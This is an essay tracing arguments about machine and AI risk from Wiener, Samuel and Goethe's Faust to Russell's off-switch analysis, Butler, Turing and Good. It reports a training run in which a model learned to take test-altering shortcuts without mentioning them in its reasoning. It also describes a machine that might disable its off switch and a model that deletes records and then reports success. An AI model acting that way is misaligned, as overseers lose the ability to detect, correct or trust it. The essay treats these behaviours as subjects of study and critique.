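Wiener was doubtful about fail-safe devices, the engineers' usual answer. A designer who knows that a pump may break can arrange for it to empty itself instead of exploding, but Wiener thought such precautions nearly useless against a danger that nobody has recognised. The father in the story could have protected his son by adding a condition to his wish, but only if he had first thought of the danger at the factory.

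Wiener preferred to keep a person in the loop. People usually get what they want by taking a step, looking at the result and adjusting the next one. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could grab if it headed for a tree. He also thought a translating machine should offer an expert several versions of each sentence to choose from, and a diagnostic machine should leave the diagnosis to the doctor. His reason was that people can handle vague ideas that a computer would have to reject as formless. Language models have since made that reason obsolete. Human checking may still be worthwhile, but its defenders can no longer assume that people are better judges of what a sentence means.

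*God and Golem, Inc.* also misstates the plot of Goethe's poem. In Wiener's version, the sorcerer orders the boy to fill a water butt, the boy uses magic because he is lazy, and the master scolds him at the end. The poem has no such order or scolding, and its apprentice wants to prove that he can do wonders. Wiener praises the boy's laziness, comparing him to the lad who supposedly tied the valve string of an early steam engine to a moving beam so that he would not have to keep pulling it. This change removes most of the pride from the story without making the flood any less severe.

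He did think that some people, whom he called gadget worshippers, were drawn to automation for bad reasons. They like subordinates who never talk back and being able to blame a dangerous decision on a device that looks objective, so a manager of this kind would see the operator's handle as a defect.

### Humility and arrogance

Wiener had put the matter in more moral terms in 1949, when *The New York Times* asked him what the ultimate machine age would be like. He wrote two drafts, but neither satisfied the editor, and the second lay in an archive for more than sixty years. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes the second draft's prediction that machines will do what people ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". In another passage, which Vice reprints, Wiener warns that every degree of independence people give a learning machine is a degree of possible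 defiance. He ends the draft, *The Machine Age*, by saying that people can be humble and live a good life with the help of machines, "or we can be arrogant and die".

Humility can have a practical meaning here. An engineer who expects to have written some of the instructions wrongly will run short trials, install gauges and keep the off switch within reach, while an arrogant one will see no need. To that extent, Wiener's last line follows from his argument. But a modest bottle-maker who trusts a six-monthly report will end up with the same 720,000 bottles as a boastful one. Wiener's two arguments imply that an inspector should examine the delay and the instructions, which can be done without judging the owner's character.

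Freethink treats the essay as an early example of a familiar panic and says Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is fair regarding mass unemployment. But his warnings about war machines were conditional, and as far as anyone knows, no government has let a learning machine decide when to start a nuclear war.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener used as evidence that machines could outdo their makers, disagreed with him in *Science* in September 1960. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel says that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out nothing that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He says that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from these by rules the programmer has specified. He argued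 that to believe otherwise, one must believe either in magic or that human beings are mechanical too.

Samuel had described the program himself the year before. As Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains, it chooses a move in three stages:

1. It works out the possible moves, the possible replies, the replies to those, and so on for several turns.
2. It gives each resulting position a score, by adding up features such as the difference in pieces, each multiplied by a weight for its importance.
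3. It works backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always pick the move that is worst for the machine, and plays the move with the best outcome.

The program could also learn by adjusting the weights. In Wiener's made-up example, a machine that weighs command of the board, mobility and pieces in the ratio 9:4:4 might change the ratio to 10:3:2 based on its wins and losses. Samuel gave his program the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features that might matter, but didn't specify how much each one mattered. After eight or ten hours of play, it could beat him.

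This result weakens the claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not gone in. Samuel was right that every step followed from his rules and that no spirit had entered the computer. But as Wiener pointed out in 1964, Samuel would not have lost if he could have foreseen the program's moves. Wiener admitted that Samuel was no expert at checkers and that he learned to beat the program again with some instruction and practice. The claim confuses two ideas, since a programmer can be the source of everything a machine does and still be unable to predict it, just as a person can write down the rule for multiplication without knowing what 7,919 times 6,841 is.

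The following year, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky (1961) took a position between the two in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He conceded that a computer can do, "in a sense, only what it is told to do". But people who do not know how to solve a problem can tell a computer to search a large space of possible solutions. They will then get an answer that they did not have when they gave the order, so they could not have checked it in advance.

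Samuel's paper contains a small example of Wiener's argument about goals. The most important feature that the program adds up is the difference in pieces, and Samuel had to specify that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that reversing the sign of this term would make the program play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would not correct the error, because the program would only get better at the give-away game. It would have no will of its own and would be following the programmer's mistaken instructions exactly. Samuel is therefore right that the machine is not a genie, but this does not answer Wiener, who had compared machines to genies because both carry out instructions literally.

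Samuel did not change his mind. In comments for an editor, Samuel (1981) praised an early-1950s paper in which Wiener had been calm about automation, and regretted the "almost paranoid obsession" with its dangers that followed. He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. In a draft, he complained that people who followed Wiener were blaming the computer for human failings. He had good grounds for his confidence in 1981, when computers had mostly been useful for storing and processing information. Yet Wiener blamed human failings too. In *The Monkey's Paw*, the father makes the mistake and the paw only carries it out. Samuel also conceded in the same draft that Wiener would have been far more worried had he foreseen how powerful computer chips would become.

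### King Midas and the off switch

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave Wiener's argument about goals a new name, the King Midas problem. In Ovid's version of the myth, the god Bacchus offers Midas any gift he likes, and Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold. His bread hardens and his wine becomes molten gold. He gets exactly what he asked for, and would starve if Bacchus did not let him wash the gift away in a river. Like Goethe's apprentice, Midas survives because someone more powerful is willing to undo what he has done.

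Nate Soares of MIRI used the broom to illustrate the same problem at about this time. In the Nautilus interview *Scary AI Is More “Fantasia” Than “Terminator”*, he said that the Disney film was a much better picture of dangerous AI than a film about killer robots, because the broom does its task too well rather than rebelling. Suppose the goal is a full cauldron and the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full. Another bucket might raise that to 99.9%, and another to 99.99%. If the goal doesn't take the floor into account, each extra bucket brings a small gain and no loss, so the broom has no reason to stop. On Soares's reading, the problem is that the job as Mickey defined it has no end, whereas Goethe's apprentice lacked a word for ending it.

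Stuart Russell's proposed remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. In 2016, he and several colleagues, including Anca Dragan, worked out why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a machine calculates that an action has a 60% chance of bringing its owner 10 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it does nothing, the benefit is 0. If it announces the plan and leaves the owner free to stop it, the owner, who knows whether the action would help or harm, will allow it only if it would help. The expected benefit is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine designed to benefit its owner therefore does best by letting the owner switch it off.

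The result depends on the machine being uncertain about the action's value. If it is certain that the action is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting for permission. If it also believes that its owner sometimes presses the switch by mistake, it would do better, by its own calculation, to disable the switch. The result also depends on the owner being able to tell a good plan from a bad one in time, which Wiener doubted. An owner who needs a month to understand a plan offers little protection against a machine that proposes a thousand a day.

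### Whether machines still take people literally

A supporter of AI can object that Wiener's literal-minded machines belong to the age of checkers programs. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing and usually grasps what people mean. If somebody asks it how to raise £200 quickly, it will not suggest the death of a son. If it were running a bath, it would know that the water should stay in the tub. This objection is stronger than Pinker's earlier version because he could only argue that a brilliant machine ought to understand a request, whereas anyone can now test whether a model does. The model's understanding also removes part of the danger, since people no longer have to foresee and write down every condition, and they can tell the model to ask when it is unsure.

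However, understanding an intention is different from adopting it. A confidence trickster understands what his victim wants but does not share the aim. Soares gave the example of natural selection, which favoured the genes that left the most copies and produced humans whose desires usually served that end. Many people now know this and use contraception anyway, because learning where a desire came from does not replace it. He argued that engineers who reward an AI system for good behaviour might similarly get a system whose goals are only loosely connected with what they meant to encourage.

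The comparison is limited because evolution could not inspect anyone's brain or change course when the pill was invented, whereas engineers can watch a model and retrain it. Soares acknowledged that they could design against the problem with enough extra work. The everyday helpfulness of language models is also evidence that training often gets them to act on what users mean. The harder cases are those in which a model would score better by doing something other than what users mean.

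Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one such case. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the working it produces on the way to an answer. A shortcut might be altering a test so that a faulty program passes it. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

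The engineers wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty applied to writing about them. The model therefore became better at avoiding the penalty, much as Samuel's program would have become better at give-away checkers. The accident also made Wiener's other problem worse, because people read a model's reasoning partly to notice when it is misbehaving. If the bottle factory fined its foreman for every surplus bottle in the stock report, the report would soon show fewer of them, and the owner would take longer to discover that the warehouse was full. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

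This was one training run, and the model need not have meant to deceive anyone. An optimist could also point out that Google found the problem during training, learned from it and published the result, which is how Pinker expects engineers to make technology safe. That reply is fair when someone can detect the failure. Google could count the unmentioned shortcuts only because it had some way of spotting them other than reading the model's reasoning. Asking the model whether it knew that users dislike shortcuts would not have exposed them, since a model can answer correctly and take the shortcut anyway.

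## Faust and the power of some people over others

If engineers could make a machine do exactly what its owner wants, they would solve the sorcerer's apprentice's problem, but the owner could still use the machine to harm other people. Critics who make the charge of domination are concerned with this danger. Russell made the charge in *Icarus*, when he feared that science would serve dominant groups. Goethe had dramatised it almost a century earlier in *Faust*, whose two parts appeared in 1808 and 1832.

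### The wager

In the old German legend, the scholar Faust sells his soul to the devil in exchange for a fixed term of service, usually twenty-four years. Goethe turned the sale into a bet. In the first part of his *Faust*, Faust has studied philosophy, law, medicine and theology and thinks he has learned nothing worth knowing. The devil Mephistopheles offers to serve him in this life if Faust will do the same for him in the next. Faust doubts that anything a devil can give would content him, so he sets his own terms and signs them in blood. If Faust ever asks a passing moment to stay because it is so beautiful, Mephistopheles may put him in chains.

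Faust loses his wager as soon as he is satisfied, so he has good reason never to stop, whereas a man who had bought pleasures could enjoy them. Before the pact, he curses patience above all else, according to Goethe-Lexicon's *Veloziferisch (Velociferian)*.

Faust's impatience soon harms other people. He seduces a young woman, Gretchen, and gives her a sleeping draught that kills her mother. He then kills her brother in a fight. Gretchen drowns the baby she has with Faust and goes to prison to await execution. At the start of the second part, spirits wash away Faust's memory of all this while he sleeps.

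The artificial being in the play does much less harm. In the second act of Part Two, Faust's former assistant, Wagner, produces a tiny man in a glass flask, the Homunculus, who is cleverer than Wagner from the moment he can speak. He describes what the unconscious Faust is dreaming, then leads Faust and Mephistopheles to Greece and leaves Wagner at home. Mephistopheles remarks to the audience that we end up depending on the creatures we have made. The Homunculus wants a proper body, so he breaks his flask against a sea-goddess's chariot and spills into the ocean, where he will have to start again as the lowest form of life. He dominates nobody, whereas Faust or the agents he sends commit the worst crimes in the play.

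### The land won from the sea

By Act V of Goethe's *Faust Part II*, Faust is extremely old and rules a stretch of coast that the Emperor granted him. A traveller comes back to thank Philemon and Baucis, an old couple who once saved him from a shipwreck there. Meadows, gardens, woods and a town now cover the place where he nearly drowned, and the sea is a blue line on the horizon.

Philemon admires the work and regrets that he was too old to help, but Baucis distrusts it. She says the labourers worked with picks and shovels by day and achieved nothing. At night there were flames and cries of pain, and by morning a dam or a canal had appeared. "Human blood was forced to flow," she says in A. S. Kline's translation. Goethe never shows the workers dying, so the audience has only her account.

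The couple's names come from Ovid. In his story, Philemon and Baucis take in two gods disguised as travellers, who later flood the unkind neighbours but spare the couple. *Some Reflections on the Philemon and Baucis Episode in Goethe's Faust* reports that Goethe denied any connection with Ovid's pair, then almost immediately admitted that the people and the situation were similar. In Goethe's version, the water has gone and the couple are in danger from their neighbour, Faust.

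Faust owns everything in sight except the couple's hut, their lime trees and a small chapel on the dune. The chapel bell torments him, and he wants to build a platform in the trees to look out over everything he has done. He has offered the couple a farm on the new land, but Baucis does not trust ground that used to be seabed. He complains that their refusal makes him tired of being just, and he tells Mephistopheles to push them aside.

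Mephistopheles, who regards war, trade and piracy as inseparable, has just come home from a voyage with twenty ships, having set out with two. He and three thugs break down the couple's door. The old people die of fright, and the intruders kill the traveller when he fights back. Scattered coals set fire to the straw, and all three bodies burn. Faust curses his agents, saying he wanted the couple moved, not dead.

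An introduction to *Goethe's Faust* finds no tragic conflict in Faust's mind over the killings, because he had given different instructions. In that respect he is like the apprentice with the broom. But even if Mephistopheles had moved the couple gently to their new farm, Faust would still have taken their home against their will to get a better view. The killings resulted from a failure of control, but the eviction was an act of domination that a more obedient agent would have made easier.

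That night, four grey women come to Faust's palace. Want, Guilt and Necessity cannot get in because he is rich, but Care slips through the keyhole and breathes on him, and he goes blind. He then orders his workers out of bed. Spirits of the dead are digging his grave, but Faust is delighted to hear their spades because he thinks his workers are digging a drainage ditch. Mephistopheles, now his overseer, puns on the German words for ditch (*Graben*) and grave (*Grab*) and predicts that the sea will eventually destroy the dikes.

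Faust tells the overseer to get more labourers by pay, enticement or press-gang. Fewer than thirty lines later, he imagines millions of free people living on free land and working every day to keep the sea out. He says he might tell such a moment to "stay a while", and then he dies.

After the First World War, Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, held up *Faust* as a guide for the new democracy. Meyer-Abich and Matussek (1993), in *Skepsis und Utopie*, think he misread it. They call Faust's vision absolutist because the constant danger from the sea justifies one man's command over everyone else. But the danger of flooding doesn't have to lead to one-man rule. Since the Middle Ages, Dutch landowners have run water boards, in which the people whose fields would flood share the cost of the dikes and have a say in who manages them.

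### Why Faust goes to heaven

Angels nevertheless carry Faust's soul to heaven, and readers have argued about why ever since. One legal explanation is that Faust never breaks the terms, because he says only that he *might* ask the moment to stay, and the moment he has in mind lies in the future. But Mephistopheles believes he has won and is standing by with the signed bond. He loses the soul because the angels pelt him with burning roses, and he is too busy lusting after the angels to notice them leaving with it. He complains, with some justification, that he was swindled.

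The angels give a different reason. They sing that they can rescue anyone who keeps striving, and that heaven will welcome him if love from above has also taken an interest in him. Goethe told his friend Johann Peter Eckermann in 1831 that these lines explain why Faust is saved. Faust's activity grows higher and purer to the end, and eternal love comes to his aid, since people cannot reach heaven by their own strength alone.

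A third explanation attributes Faust's salvation mainly to Gretchen. She is now among the penitents around the Virgin Mary and pleads for the man who ruined her, but nobody consults Philemon and Baucis.

The introduction to *Goethe's Faust* quotes a passage in which Nietzsche mocks the plot, where a great scholar needs a devil's help to seduce a seamstress and gets into heaven by a trick. The ending does not show that Faust was entitled to the lime trees, even if an admirer of ambition reads it as a pardon for anyone who strives hard enough, because a pardon implies an offence.

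### Goethe on machinery and speed

Goethe wrote more directly about machines in his last novel, *Wilhelm Meister's Journeyman Years* (*Wilhelm Meisters Wanderjahre*, second edition, 1829). In its best-known passage, Frau Susanne, who runs a cotton business among the hand spinners and weavers of a mountain district, says that the spread of machinery frightens her. She compares it to a thunderstorm that is rolling towards them slowly but has taken its direction and will strike. She pictures the lively valleys emptying and returning to the solitude of centuries ago.

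Susanne sees two choices, both sad. She can install machines herself and hasten the ruin, or emigrate with the best of her people. She would despise herself for plundering the weavers. Her assistant urges her to build at once, because a clever craftsman nearby may do it first, and they would then have to copy him on worse terms. She admits that she cannot answer this. Everyone in the valley has a reason to bring in the machines, though nobody is proud and almost everybody would prefer the machines to stay away. Meyer-Abich and Matussek note that the novel explicitly offers no third choice.

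The same novel contains the word *veloziferisch*, which Goethe made from the Italian *velocità* (speed) and the German *luziferisch* (devilish). Goethe-Lexicon traces it to an unsent postscript of 1825. Writers on the pace of modern life, such as the sociologist Hartmut Rosa, now apply it widely, but in the original passage Goethe is mostly complaining about newspapers. He says there is one for every time of day, so whatever anyone does or even plans gets dragged into public, and the age lets nothing ripen. In a letter he also grumbled about railways, express mail and steamships. He thought that beyond a certain pace things no longer have time to grow, but he did not object to speed itself, and in one of his early poems the speaker urges a coachman to hurry.

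Susanne's case suggests that having time to act is not enough. Her storm approaches slowly and everyone can see it, but nobody acts because no single person in the valley can stop it.

### Berman's developer

The American political theorist Marshall Berman gave the most influential modern account of Act V in *All That Is Solid Melts into Air* (1982). He reads the play as a "tragedy of development" in which Faust is first a dreamer, then a lover and finally a developer. Faust discovers that he can develop his own powers only by transforming the world around him. This takes enormous energy and obedient labour, and whatever stood there before has to be cleared away, so the drive that creates the new land also destroys the old couple. Anderson, in *Modernity and Revolution*, sums up Berman's Faust as "unbinding the self in binding back the sea".

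Berman thought the murder was evil in a characteristically modern way because it is indirect. Faust wants the hut gone and doesn't want to hear how. A minister who signs a clearance order may be equally surprised to learn later that somebody was still inside. The Nation's *Marxism With Soul* describes how Robert Moses, who planned New York's highways, drove an expressway through Berman's childhood neighbourhood in the Bronx. Yet Berman admired Faust, according to The Wilson Quarterly, while acknowledging the harm to people, including Faust's own obsolescence.

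A critic in The New York Review of Books objected that much of the play does not fit Berman's reading, and asked what Faust is developing in a Leipzig wine cellar or on a mountain full of witches. Berman also leaves out the first three acts of Part Two. These are fair objections to his account of the whole play, but they do little to weaken his account of the last act.

Faust's achievement in reclaiming the land may be separable from his crimes. The dikes and the harbour already exist when he orders the eviction of Baucis and Philemon, and their plot would add only a view, so he could have left them alone and kept all the land he had reclaimed. The workers' deaths are harder to separate from the project, though Baucis connects them with dams that went up overnight, and slower work might have killed fewer. The same impatience drives both the good and the harm Faust does, but another builder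 could have made the land without the murders.

The play also exposes a weakness in weighing (*p* − *q*) × *H* against *B*. Faust hopes to settle millions of people, and the losses are three dead in a hut and an unknown number of labourers. An assessor who simply adds up gains and losses may well decide in Faust's favour. That calculation leaves out that the gains and losses fall on different people, and that the losers had refused. An assessor who takes the charge of domination seriously has to ask separately who decides, who bears the losses, and whether they can refuse.

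### Lewis on the power to shape descendants

C. S. Lewis, the English literary scholar and Christian writer, turned this complaint into a general argument in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He wrote that Faustus, in Christopher Marlowe's older version of the story, wants "gold and guns and girls" from the devils, not knowledge.

Lewis argues that what we call man's power over nature is a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. He begins with the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. Someone who pays for a flight is no more powerful than a man who pays others to carry him, since the aeroplane's owner can refuse to take him. Anyone can also be the target of a bomber or of propaganda. With contraception, people already alive decide who else will live.

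Lewis then extends the argument across generations. Every generation has some power over the next because it raises the children, but so far parents and teachers have mostly passed on values that they believed bound them too. Lewis imagines a generation that learns, through eugenics and scientific education, to give its descendants whatever character it likes. All later generations would be weaker, however good their machines, because that generation would have decided in advance how those machines would be used. A few planners within the powerful generation, whom Lewis calls the Conditioners, would make these decisions.

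The planners cannot consult traditional morality, because they now regard it as one more thing to manufacture. Lewis thinks they will have only their impulses to guide them, and these come from heredity, digestion and the weather. So the blind natural impulses of a handful of people will rule all of mankind just when man seems to have conquered nature completely.

The last step of Lewis's argument is too quick, because people who doubt that morality has any foundation outside human minds usually go on loving their children and keeping their promises. But his objection to the planners doesn't depend on that step. Even kind and sensible planners would be choosing for people who can never vote them out. The bigger gap is in the middle of the argument. Teenagers have gone on disagreeing with their parents under every method of education so far, so it isn't clear that planners could decide what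 later generations will value.

### Mumford's megamachine

C. S. Lewis feared planners who might exist one day, but Lewis Mumford, an American historian of cities and technology, thought that people had already been living inside a machine made of people, on and off, for five thousand years. He called it the "megamachine". In *The Myth of the Machine* (two volumes, 1967 and 1970), he argued that the first great machine was the workforce that built the Egyptian pyramids. He meant "machine" almost literally, because the workers were specialised parts that moved under central control to do work. The machine depended on scribes to carry orders and keep records, and on everyone believing that the king was a god. Mumford thought that modern states had rebuilt it with better components.

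Mumford answers a question that Lewis leaves open: why people put up with others having such power over them. He thought that the ancient form of this power relied heavily on fear and awe, while the modern form relies on a bribe. Each person gets a share of the system's abundant goods, on condition that they want only what it supplies.

Excavations at Giza suggest that the ancient builders were less like cogs than Mumford supposed. They ate plenty of beef, and one work gang called itself the "Drunkards of Menkaure" after the king whose pyramid it was building. This evidence fits Mumford's point about belief better than his point about fear.

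McGlynn (2026), in *AI and the Myth of the Machine*, applies Mumford to the AI industry. He starts from a talk in Washington by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who described AI as a "promised land" that humanity can reach only by passing through the eye of a needle without killing itself. McGlynn thinks the industry's optimists and pessimists disagree only about how dangerous the passage is. Both assume that better technology means a better life, which Mumford called the myth of the machine. McGlynn compares the myth to theodicy, the branch of theology that explains evil without blaming God, because people who believe the myth credit technology with every benefit and blame every harm on careless or wicked users.

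This is a good description of a bad habit in assessing technology, and critics can have the opposite habit. Life expectancy in the United States rose by more than thirty years in Mumford's lifetime, and as McGlynn notes, Mumford asked whether any sensible person mourns the Stone Age. A fair assessment would count both penicillin and nerve gas, under the same rules.

### Weizenbaum on what computers should not do

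Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who warned Pinker's class against speech recognition, had a more personal reason for alarm. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. His secretary, who had watched him write it, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists proposed that such programs might treat several hundred patients an hour.

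In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argues that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can. He distinguishes deciding, which means calculating an answer by rules, from choosing, which requires judgement. A person's judgement about other people comes from having been a child, having a body, and having loved and lost someone. A computer has a different history, so however intelligent it becomes, its intelligence will be alien to human concerns, and it should not act as a judge or a psychiatrist. When John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, asked what a judge knows that people cannot tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought the question itself was monstrous.

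His political argument was that computers, which many people called revolutionary, had mostly preserved the institutions that bought them. An overloaded bureaucracy that might have had to break up or share its work could buy a computer and stay as it was. Its programs then grew, as one programmer after another patched them, until nobody understood them and nobody had to answer for the results. During the secret bombing of Cambodia, officers arranged for Pentagon computers to turn true reports of air strikes into false ones, and senior officials believed the printouts because they came from a computer.

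McCarthy replied in a hostile review that moralising which is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. If some uses of computers are off limits, somebody has to decide which ones, and that person will have power over everyone who wants a forbidden use. A lonely man may prefer the company of an alien intelligence to none, and it is hard to see why Weizenbaum should choose for him. The argument about responsibility is stronger because it does not depend on what computers can understand. An official could use even a perfectly wise program to avoid responsibility for his decisions.

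### Whether talk of extinction serves the AI companies

Pope Leo applies the charge to AI in paragraphs 107 to 110 of *Magnifica humanitas*, where he considers who sets the values of AI systems. A company whose model answers children's questions every evening, in a tone the company chose, has at least the beginnings of a practical way to form the character of a whole generation, something Lewis's planners lacked.

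Philip Ball's essay in Prospect in October 2026 goes further and treats warnings of extinction as part of the problem. Ball was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, who accused the company and OpenAI, his previous employer, of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Ball finds it odd that a junior researcher could set off a political scramble by repeating what others had said for years. He thinks most commentators assumed that the people who make the technology know best.

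He argues, roughly, that anyone who says a product might kill everybody is also saying that it is astonishingly powerful, so enthusiasts and prophets of doom both advertise its power. On this account, the public comes to see the industry's staff as the only real experts and treats outside critics as professional sceptics. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by Ball, complains about "how expertise is being constructed" in the news. Politicians then write rules for an imaginary machine and neglect the problems with the real one, including stolen texts, resource-hungry data centres, lost jobs and its influence over public life. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns that they will "lose sight of where the real power lies".

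Ball thinks the executives have told the story so successfully that they now believe it themselves, and he does not accuse them of lying. He objects to the frame, meaning the way of presenting an issue that determines what counts as the problem, its cause and its remedy.

He is right that a warning can flatter the person who gives it, but the warning may still be true. A locksmith who says your door is easy to force is hoping to sell you a lock, but you should still check the door. A listener should give such testimony less weight but not treat it as evidence of safety. Suppose you think there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and a disinterested expert would warn you 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The expert's warning should raise your estimate to about 30% (0.04 ÷ 0.135). A salesman who would warn you 80% of the time in either case gives you no information,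 so your estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall because of his motive.

Many people who warn about AI also gain little from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Coxon gave up his job. Books about the end of the world do bring their writers some readers, but a book that calls for a halt is a poor way to promote the companies that would have to stop. When Wiener gave his warning in 1960, there was no AI industry for him to promote, and the reassuring reply came from Samuel, whose employer sold computers.

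Ball could answer that a sincere warning may have the same effect on its audience as a cynical one. Experiments can test this claim, and one by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not make people less worried about present harms. Stilgoe may still be right about legislators, though, because they have less time than newspaper readers.

The two dangers can also arise together, as they do for Faust. His power over his labourers is greatest on the night his overseer deceives him about what they are digging. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and clerks, who sometimes refuse an order. If a small group replaced them with AI systems, it could dominate everyone else, and if the systems then went wrong, no one would be left to refuse. A rule that let outside inspectors examine the most powerful systems would help against both dangers. Other remedies would reduce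 one danger but increase the other. Putting all advanced AI in the hands of one trusted body, for example, might end a reckless race, but it would also give that body unprecedented power over other people.

### Telling hype from honest alarm

Private documents would be the best evidence for distinguishing self-promotion from honest alarm. In the lawsuits of the 1990s, tobacco companies' internal papers showed that they had known about the dangers of smoking while denying them in public. If internal papers showed AI executives assuring each other that the risk of extinction is negligible while warning of it on television, that would show their warnings to be hype.

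Without such papers, an outsider can look at what the speaker asks for and at the details of the warning. A company that wants rules that would bind its own next model is more believable than one whose rules would mainly burden smaller rivals. Saying "Our model may be too powerful for humanity" is good advertising, but a report that the model deleted a customer's records in four trials out of a hundred, and then wrote that everything had gone well, makes the product look unreliable. Other engineers can also try to repeat the trials.

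When a company keeps building AI that its executives call dangerous, that is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems. Critics reasonably ask why anyone would keep making something they believed might kill them. But Susanne expected the machines to empty the valleys and still had no answer to her assistant, who wanted to install them before a neighbour did. An executive who expects a disaster and gives in to the same argument can be both sincere and dangerous.

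Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but people can resign over mistaken beliefs. Even if every alarmed employee is honest, their resignations cannot establish what the next machine will be able to do, so Ball's demand for many kinds of expertise is reasonable.

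## The case that the danger does not depend on anyone's pride

Susanne, the cotton manufacturer in Goethe's novel, has none of Faust's ambition. She dreads the new machines but may have to install them anyway, because a neighbour will if she doesn't. Later writers have argued that similar competition could lead people to lose control of powerful machines, even if no maker is arrogant. If they are right, replacing a proud executive at an AI company with a humble one might change very little.

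### Butler's machines

Samuel Butler, a 27-year-old Englishman running a sheep farm in New Zealand, gave an early version of the argument in June 1863. *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter he signed "Cellarius", appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. It applied the theory in Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that the pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, and that this does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He believed that machines therefore develop much faster than animals, and he predicted that they would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world".

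Nobody has to want this outcome for it to happen. A mine owner who buys a better pump only wants a dry mine. The machines need no ambition either, and Butler imagines them as calm and free from greed. He expects them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they will depend on people to feed, repair and reproduce them. That dependence would protect people less if machines could make other machines without help, which he thought was a long way off.

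The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine at once. Butler takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that people are already slaves. That does not follow, because people cannot give up wheat either, and they are not slaves to it.

In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler describes a country that took similar advice. After a civil war, its people destroyed every machine invented in the previous 271 years. The tract that persuaded them, "The Book of the Machines", also argues that anyone who stops improving machinery falls behind rivals who carry on, and may starve, so even a person who fears the machines has to keep helping them. Another Erewhonian replies that machines are only extra limbs, and that a man with a spade has simply lengthened his forearm. That comparison fits tools like the spade, which do nothing until somebody picks them up.

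Butler may have been joking. Some critics thought *Erewhon* made fun of Darwin, and in May 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin to deny it. In the letter, which Darwin Online prints with *Samuel Butler's lost dialogue* (Jones, 1912), he says that he first developed the idea "for mere fun" and put it in the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd claim plausible. His concealed target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion*, an eighteenth-century defence of Christianity. But he was apologising to a man he revered, so the letter may not settle the matter. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled asking himself why machines should not become complicated enough to count as living, since people were doing their best to make them so. Perhaps he began with a joke and then found it hard to refute. The comparison with evolution is the weaker part of his case, because watches don't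 reproduce, but his point about competition doesn't depend on it.

### Turing and Good

Alan Turing cited Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory* (1951), a lecture to the '51 Society in Manchester, nine years before Wiener discussed Butler in *Science*. Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He thought intellectuals would oppose the machines for fear of losing their jobs, but said they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. In a radio talk the same year, he added that people would feel greatly humbled even if they could keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments.

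Readers have wondered whether Turing was joking too. In 2004 the philosopher Jack Copeland, who edited his papers, dismissed these predictions as "comic-strip stuff", a judgement that is less convincing now. But Turing's argument does not explain how machines that outthink people would come to control them. Many professors outthink government ministers without taking over the government. Somebody would have to give the machines power, and the competition Butler described is a reason people might.

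The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, made the argument more precise. He completed *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) in 1964. The central passage, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes in full, has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
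2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

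In the third step, Good claims slightly more than he has shown. A machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to design a machine better than itself. The fourth step also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. If the first machine's successor is 10 points more able on some scale, the next gain is 5 points, and each later gain is half the one before, the improvements never stop but their total never reaches 20 points. If each gain is instead a tenth larger than the last, the total has no limit except a physical one.

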